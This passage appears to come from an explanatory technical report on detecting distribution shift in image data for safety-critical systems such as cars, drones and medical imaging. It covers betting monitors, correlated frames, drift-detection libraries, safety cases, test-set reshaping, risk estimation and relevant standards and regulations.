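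Related tests have worked on camera data. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) set the threshold at 100, which limits false alarms to 1 percent of runs. The method gave two false alarms in 300 runs of a simulated aircraft without a shift. In another experiment, it detected a change of camera angle in all 100 trials, after 22 time steps on average. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) used a camera on a robot that floats across a smooth granite table. Its test detected a change of surroundings after 18 steps, compared with 58 for an older betting method, and neither gave a false alarm. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) applied the bets to a network's outputs, and slightly brighter ImageNet photographs were enough to trigger an alarm.

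### Learning what to bet on

A single betting game works poorly if the shift comes late. A gambler who keeps staking a fifth of the money on guesses no better than chance typically loses about 2 percent per image. After 1,000 ordinary images, only about a billionth of the starting money is left, and winning back the loss would take roughly 1,000 shifted images. Smaller stakes reduce these losses but also slow the growth after a shift.

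Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, build on a remedy that adds a new unit of money at every step. The total is

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t), starting from M₀ = 0

where r_t is the return on the latest bet. Some of the money is always new, so earlier losses can't ruin the monitor. The guarantee changes too. An alarm at 1/α now means that false alarms come at least 1/α images apart on average, not that the chance of ever having one is at most α. A clinic with 80 patients a day, one image each, and 250 working days a year would set the threshold at 20,000 to have about one false alarm a year. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes only about 3.3 times as long to reach as a threshold of 20.

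The method by Zhou and colleagues learns the likely shift from the stream itself. At each step, it estimates when a change might have occurred, trains a simple classifier to distinguish the images before and after that moment, and bets that the next image will look like the later group. If f_t(x) is the classifier's score for image x, the return is

r_t = f_t(X_t) − average of f_t over the calibration images

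The calibration images are a small set collected before monitoring starts. The classifier never trains on them, because their average score would then no longer be a fair estimate of the score for an ordinary image. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, but in simulations 30 images were enough to keep false alarms near or below the intended rate.

The image experiments used photographs of seabirds. Each stream had 50 ordinary images followed by 300 from a collection where one kind of bird was more common. The share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17 to 64 percent in one experiment, and the share with white crowns rose from 30 to 95 percent in the other. One version of the monitor used features from CLIP. Another used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the images, such as whether the bird had a yellow bill, and bet on the answers.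 A third version averaged the two.

The averaged version was fastest in both experiments, followed by the question-based version. For yellow bills, the CLIP version was about as fast as a fixed monitor set up in advance to look for them. For white crowns, all the learning monitors were much faster than the fixed ones. The questions also help explain an alarm. In the white-crown experiment, the language model sometimes learned the opposite question, whether the bird had a dark head, which works just as well.

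These shifts were large. Total variation can reach 0.47 for the bills and 0.65 for the crowns, compared with about 0.16 to 0.26 in the PadChest experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues. The streams had only 50 images before the change, and the monitor used 30 of them to gather data without betting, so the experiments provide little evidence about detection after a year without a shift. Zhou's team checked false alarms directly for the CLIP version but relied on the method's design for the question-based version, which cost a median of $3.42 in language-model fees per yellow-bill stream.

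### Why neighbouring video frames are a problem

Nearly all of these guarantees assume that images are independent of one another. Two video frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene. Suppose a feature has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between neighbouring frames, and the correlation fades by the same factor with each further frame. For estimating an average, n frames are then worth about

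n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent images. The 120 frames in SafeML's four-second buffer would be worth about six. A permutation test that shuffled single frames would treat them as 120, and would often report a shift just because the car had spent four seconds behind the same lorry.

Dependence between successive data points makes it unclear what counts as a shift. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) describes a process that starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and switches sign once, at a random time. Both values are equally likely at every moment, so the distribution never changes, yet every run contains an abrupt change. Similarly, if cars enter a tunnel at random times, the fleet's images may have the same distribution all day even though each car's images change suddenly.

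Treating correlated frames as independent makes error margins too narrow. The usual remedy is to resample or shuffle blocks of neighbouring frames instead of single frames. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a study of streamed video scenes, calculates its error margins this way and bases the block length on how long the correlation lasts. On one scene, any length from 10 to 50 frames gave nearly the same margin.

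For a two-sample test, a carmaker could cut its recordings into blocks long enough to be nearly independent and shuffle the blocks between the reference and target sets. A short recording contains little evidence because it yields few blocks. With four blocks in each set, the p-value can't fall below 0.029, the same limit as in the earlier example with eight images, even if each block holds thousands of frames. Recording more journeys therefore helps much more than recording more frames per second.

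Medical images come in natural blocks. Roschewitz's team, for example, kept the images from each mammography examination together when shuffling. A hospital can do the same, or use one image per patient.

Correlation between frames is also a problem for betting tests. If the last ten frames showed a tunnel, the next one probably will too, so a monitor that learns from recent frames can win its bets without any lasting shift. The game is then no longer fair, and Ville's inequality doesn't apply. Betting once per journey, or on frames far enough apart, would make the game closer to fair, but the monitor would take longer to detect a real fault.

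### Three open-source tools on aerial images

A team can monitor its network with an existing open-source library. Almansour and Tonguz compared three of these on aerial photographs. Alibi-Detect and NannyML compare windows of images with a reference set, while PyTorch-OOD scores images one at a time. The drop in accuracy from 98 to 84 percent mentioned earlier was for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on the UC Merced collection. A newer transformer network lost 7 points on the same images. On a second collection, AID, ResNet-18 lost 9 points and the transformer lost 5.

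Almansour and Tonguz ran the window tests on features from just before the classification layer, using windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally detected more shifts. With ResNet-18 on UC Merced, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test, did well even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance detected few shifts until the window grew. The ranking varied with the network and the image collection. They scored each test by the share of shifted windows that caused an alarm. Without the same rate for unshifted windows, readers can't distinguish a sensitive test from one that raises many alarms whether or not the data has shifted.

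The same KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, so speed depends on the software as well as the statistical method. The timings leave out the wait for the window to fill, which will usually matter more than the computation. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs over a minute to collect 64.

Single-image scores can be computed without this wait, and they took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on the test computer. But they separated the two collections poorly, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.77. A threshold that caught 95 percent of the UC Merced images would also have flagged 83 to 88 percent of the ordinary ones.

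Weak scores can still be useful when averaged over a window of images. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.72 means the two averages are about 0.8 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of 16 independent images reduces the spread by a factor of four, which would raise the AUC to about 0.99. A drone could therefore use the same quick scores to check each photograph as it arrives and to test the average of the last 16 for a shift, provided the photographs don't all show the same field.

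## Using the measurements in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim the developers want others to accept, evidence in the form of test results and other records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Developers usually split a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each one directly.

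Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its pedestrian detector is safe enough for one city, and has decided that this requires an error rate below 2 percent. The safety case would need at least four narrower claims.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The error rate on the test set is below 2 percent | Results on labelled test images |
| The test set represents the city's roads | Records of place, time and weather, plus a distance between test images and images from the city |
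| The carmaker will notice if this stops being true | The monitor's detection rate for realistic shifts, and its false alarm rate |
| The car stays safe after an alarm | Tests of the backup system or of the handover to a driver |

A distance between image collections supports the second claim, without which the test result applies only to the test set. The records come first because they are easier to interpret, but a distance can reveal differences that nobody thought to record.

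The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published guidance on safety arguments for cars. A draft of its *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) includes an example in which developers attach a supporting argument to an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. A distribution distance can help support an assumption such as "the test images represent the city."

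The third claim uses the distance to trigger action. The carmaker has to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. It might label a few hundred recent images, restrict the system to daytime or, as in SafeML, ask the driver to take over.

A check that controls when automation may run can itself be a hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly accepts a road as suitable, drivers may let go where they still need to steer. The usual analysis of hardware and software faults gave this function no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. A second analysis considered what happens when the software works as built but misjudges the road, and found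 that severe injuries were possible. A distance monitor that controls when automation may run would need its own claims and evidence in the safety case.

### What a changed mix does to the error rate

Suppose the detector makes errors on 1 percent of daytime images and 5 percent of night images. If a share s of the images comes from the night, the overall error rate in percent is

1 × (1 − s) + 5 × s = 1 + 4s

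A network has an error rate of 1.4 percent on a test set with 10 percent night images. If 40 percent of the images in operation are taken at night, the error rate rises to 2.6 percent. A claim that the rate is below 2 percent is then false, even though the network's error rates on day images and on night images have not changed.

The error rate reaches 2 percent when a quarter of the images are taken at night. The carmaker can monitor that share with a clock instead of a statistical distance. This is a good reason to report a separate error rate for each condition as well as the average. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which developers divide an overall safety criterion into targets for each class of driving scenario.

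The new average is less certain than the original one. In a test set of 10,000 independent images, only 1,000 were taken at night, so the 95 percent margin on the night error rate is about 1.4 points either way. The margin is about 0.2 points for the original average and 0.6 points for the new one.

The calculation also assumes that night images in operation resemble those in the test set. If the test images show lit streets and the cars now use unlit roads, the night error rate may be well above 5 percent. A distance is useful here, as long as the carmaker compares night images only with other night images.

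### Why a small distance is not enough

Under covariate shift, the error rate cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two image distributions:

|error in operation − error on test distribution| ≤ TV

However, safety cases often depend on very small error rates. A total variation distance of 0.01 could raise the error rate from 1.4 to 2.4 percent. Even an ideal domain classifier would then be only 50.5 percent accurate and would need about 27,000 held-out images for an even chance of detecting the shift at the 0.05 significance level.

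A safety case should report how large a difference is consistent with the data, not just that a test found none. Suppose a team compares the brightness of 500 independent images with a very large reference set and measures a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 3 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is about 6 points, so the true gap could be as large as about 9 points. With 10,000 images, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points.

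If the encoder's output doesn't reflect a change in the images, adding more images won't help detect it. The team can check for this by comparing images of dry and wet roads, and can include the result in the safety case. No encoder can reveal concept shift, such as a decision that someone pushing a bicycle now counts as a pedestrian.

Rare hazards also hardly affect a comparison of whole collections. Suppose a child runs into the road in 1 of every 100,000 images, and the detector misses half of these children. If the cars then start to drive near schools and the frequency rises to 1 in 10,000, the detector misses 50 children per million images instead of 5. This change adds less than 0.0001 to the total variation and less than 0.005 percentage points to the average error rate.

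Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as an event's frequency multiplied by its severity, so a rare but severe event can matter as much as a frequent one. Standard training and testing usually give every image the same weight. The carmaker therefore needs separate tests for children running into the road, with enough examples to measure the error rate.

### Reshaping the test set to match operation

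When the mix changes in ways that nobody can count with a clock, a team can try to adjust the test set automatically. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose a method for cases where a car can't store its images or get labels for them. It works as follows:

1. Choose some of the network's neurons, the units that compute its internal values, and divide the range of each into bins.
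2. In operation, count how often each neuron's value falls into each bin. The car doesn't need to keep the images.
3. Make the same counts for the labelled test set.
4. Remove as few test images as possible until the two sets of counts match closely.
5. Recompute the error rate, or another measure of safety performance, on the remaining test images.

The bins must cover every value that could occur. Pixel values have known limits, so a single pass through the network gives conservative limits for each neuron. In a small example from the paper, one neuron's values lie between 0 and 14 and another's between 0 and 5, so five bins of width 3 cover both.

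Cheng and colleagues define two measures of similarity. Let t_ij be the share of test images for which neuron i falls into bin j, and let o_ij be the corresponding share in operation. The first measure, κ-KL similarity, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and requires for every neuron that

Σ_j t_ij ln(t_ij / o_ij) ≤ κ

The second, ε-portion similarity, requires for every neuron and every bin that

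|o_ij − t_ij| ≤ ε

The first measure is infinite if any test images fall into a bin that stays empty in operation. It also contains a logarithm, which rules out the kind of optimisation the team wanted to use, so they use the second measure to reshape the test set.

Let n be the number of test images and n_ij the number in bin j for neuron i. For each test image x, the variable b_x is 1 if the method removes the image and 0 if it keeps it. The task is to minimise Σ b_x while keeping, for every neuron and bin,

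−ε ≤ o_ij − (n_ij − Σ_{x in bin j} b_x) / (n − Σ_x b_x) ≤ ε

Multiplying by the denominator turns these conditions into linear inequalities. The result is a mixed integer linear program, a standard type of problem for which solvers exist. The team needs a solver when there are several neurons, because removing one image changes the counts for all of them at once. If there were only one neuron, the team could remove images from the overfull bins.

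In the day and night example, suppose the test set has 900 daytime images and 100 night images, and one neuron clearly separates them. To reach 40 percent night images, the method would remove 750 daytime images, leaving 150 daytime and 100 night images. The expected error rate on these 250 images is again 2.6 percent, and the method needs no record of the time of day. But with so few images, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way.

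Cheng and colleagues tested the reshaping on handwritten digits. They made a test set in which sevens, eights and nines each made up about 20 percent of the images, and an operational set of 5,300 images in which these digits were much rarer. They used 20 neurons near the output, bins of width 1 and an ε of 0.01. The solver searched among 7,000 to 20,000 removable images and usually found the smallest set to remove in under 15 minutes on a laptop.

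In most of the experiments, reshaping brought the class frequencies of the test set closer to those of the operational set, although the solver used no labels. The team calls the results preliminary, and they did not recompute the error rate on the reshaped set and compare it with the true rate in operation. The experiment therefore supports the fourth step but doesn't test the fifth. Changing the class frequencies is also a favourable case, because neurons near the output respond strongly to the class.

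The method assumes covariate shift and that the chosen neurons capture the differences that matter, so images that produce the same neuron values must have the same average error rate in the test set as in operation. If fog hid pedestrians, so that foggy streets produced the neuron values typical of empty ones, the method would keep a larger share of empty streets, on which the detector makes few errors. The estimated error rate would then fall while the true rate rose.

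Matching each neuron separately can also miss combinations of conditions. If one neuron responds to rain and another to darkness, their counts may be the same whether the rain falls by day or by night, even though rainy nights may be much harder for the detector. Finally, removing images can't add conditions that the test set lacks. If the neurons respond to snow and the test set has none, the solver may find no match, which would be a useful warning.

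### Estimating risk while the network runs

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use an event tree, a tool from nuclear and aerospace engineering. An event tree lists what might happen, how likely each event is and what follows from it. The first branch here is whether an image comes from a shifted domain, and the second is whether the network's prediction is correct. If p is the share of shifted images, then

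accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on familiar images + p × accuracy on shifted images

This is the day and night calculation again, except that p is unknown. The team estimates it with a detector that checks single images or small batches. Let r be the share that the detector flags, TPR the share of shifted images it flags and TNR the share of familiar images it passes. Then

p = [r − (1 − TNR)] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

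This is the same formula that converted the share of flagged X-rays into the prevalence of disease. For example, if TPR and TNR are both 0.9 and the detector flags 30 percent of the images, the estimated share of shifted images is 25 percent. One of the team's networks, which identifies animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, was right on 87 percent of familiar validation images and 31 percent of images from other cameras. If a quarter of the images were shifted, its estimated accuracy would be 73 percent.

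Across five image collections, the event tree's accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. Assuming that accuracy had stayed at its validation level worked about as well when shifts were rare, but often gave errors at least ten times as large as the event tree's when shifts were frequent.

The estimate depends on the quality of the detector and of the labelled examples of shifted images. On one collection, the average of TPR and TNR was 0.61 for the best detector. The divisor in the formula is then 0.22, which makes any sampling error in r more than four times as large. The method also treats all shifted images as equally difficult. A network that outlines polyps, growths in the bowel, succeeded on 71, 74 and 33 percent of the images in three other collections. If a team calibrated the method on the first of these and then received images like those in the third,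 it would expect an accuracy of 71 percent on them when the actual accuracy was 33 percent.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also assign a cost to each outcome. In an illustration based on US medical costs, an examination costs $635, and a missed polyp adds $6,100. Having a clinician check every case would cost $1,925 per patient, so they treat that figure as the highest tolerable risk. A network working alone reaches this limit when it fails on about 21 percent of cases, which happened once roughly 40 percent of the images were shifted. If a clinician checked every image the detector flagged, the cost stayed below the limit until about 90 percent were shifted.

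The estimated costs were close to the true ones for the system with the detector. For the network alone, they were clearly too low when shifts were frequent, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety case.

### What standards and regulators require

As of December 2026, the main standards for cars are ISO 21448, from 2022, and ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera that can't recognise a pedestrian in poor light. Developers have to define how much remaining risk is acceptable. One common principle is that the automated function should pose no more risk than a competent human driver.

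Abrecht and colleagues explain that two clauses of ISO 21448 are particularly relevant to domain mismatch. Clause 11 requires developers to validate that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor cars in the field to check the risk estimate and to find new risks as the surroundings change.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI, including clauses on preparing and maintaining datasets, collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists the dataset properties that the standard covers, including representativeness, completeness and independence between datasets. The paper also makes its own suggestion of using the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences to detect drift, but gives no limit for either.

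The ISO document also has a clause on designing metrics and thresholds. But ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology is changing too quickly, for ISO to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. Each project therefore has to build its own safety argument.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with non-binding guidance on machine learning. It covers systems that assist people and, at its second level, systems that work with them as a team. MLEAP, a two-year project for EASA, examined how to verify that data are complete and representative. It proposed a grid for choosing among several methods instead of prescribing one distance.

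In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends validation data that represent the intended patients. It also warns that performance may degrade in use and advises that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The guidance is nonbinding and is labeled "Not for Implementation". It was still a draft in May 2026, according to a guide by the medical-device specialist Ran Chen (2026).

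The EU's AI Act will impose duties on providers of high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to take account of the place and setting of use. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own sectors' rules.

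The AI Act is in force, but the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The EU delayed the requirements partly to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to apply the law. Those standards may eventually give more detail on how to measure representativeness.

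None of these standards, guidance documents or laws sets a general distance below which test data count as representative. A hospital or carmaker has to choose its own measure and defend the choice.

### Whether to set a fixed threshold

Fixed numerical thresholds make evidence easier to audit. If a carmaker specifies the encoder, the sample size and the threshold before it collects the data, an auditor can repeat the calculation, and the carmaker can't change the threshold after seeing an unfavorable result.

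Such a check can be simple. One example requirement in the paper by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues is that a dataset contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 10,000 annotated images all taken on sunny afternoons would pass, so a requirement can be easy to audit without measuring what matters for safety.

A distance limit taken from another project may not suit the current one. The Fréchet inception distance falls as the sets grow, so a well-matched set of 2,000 images could fail a limit suited to 25,000. A limit chosen for one encoder or task may also be unsuitable for another.

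White, Hond and Asgari (2020), in *Quantifying Dataset Properties for Systematic Artificial Neural Network Classifier Verification*, propose a measure of the difference between training and test sets and suggest a more flexible requirement, which could specify how performance may vary with this difference. For example, it might allow the error rate to rise by at most 0.1 points per unit of distance. This connects the distance to the loss of performance, but a team would have to check the relation separately for each kind of shift it expects.

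A team can best defend a threshold that it derives from the error rate it can tolerate. In the pedestrian example, the 2 percent limit on errors gives a limit of 25 percent for night images. For blur, the team could take labelled images, blur them more and more until the error rate reaches 2 percent, and set the alarm somewhat below the distance at that point. In the safety case, the team could then show an auditor both the threshold and the reason for it. The team would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the network, the encoder or the number of images per comparison.
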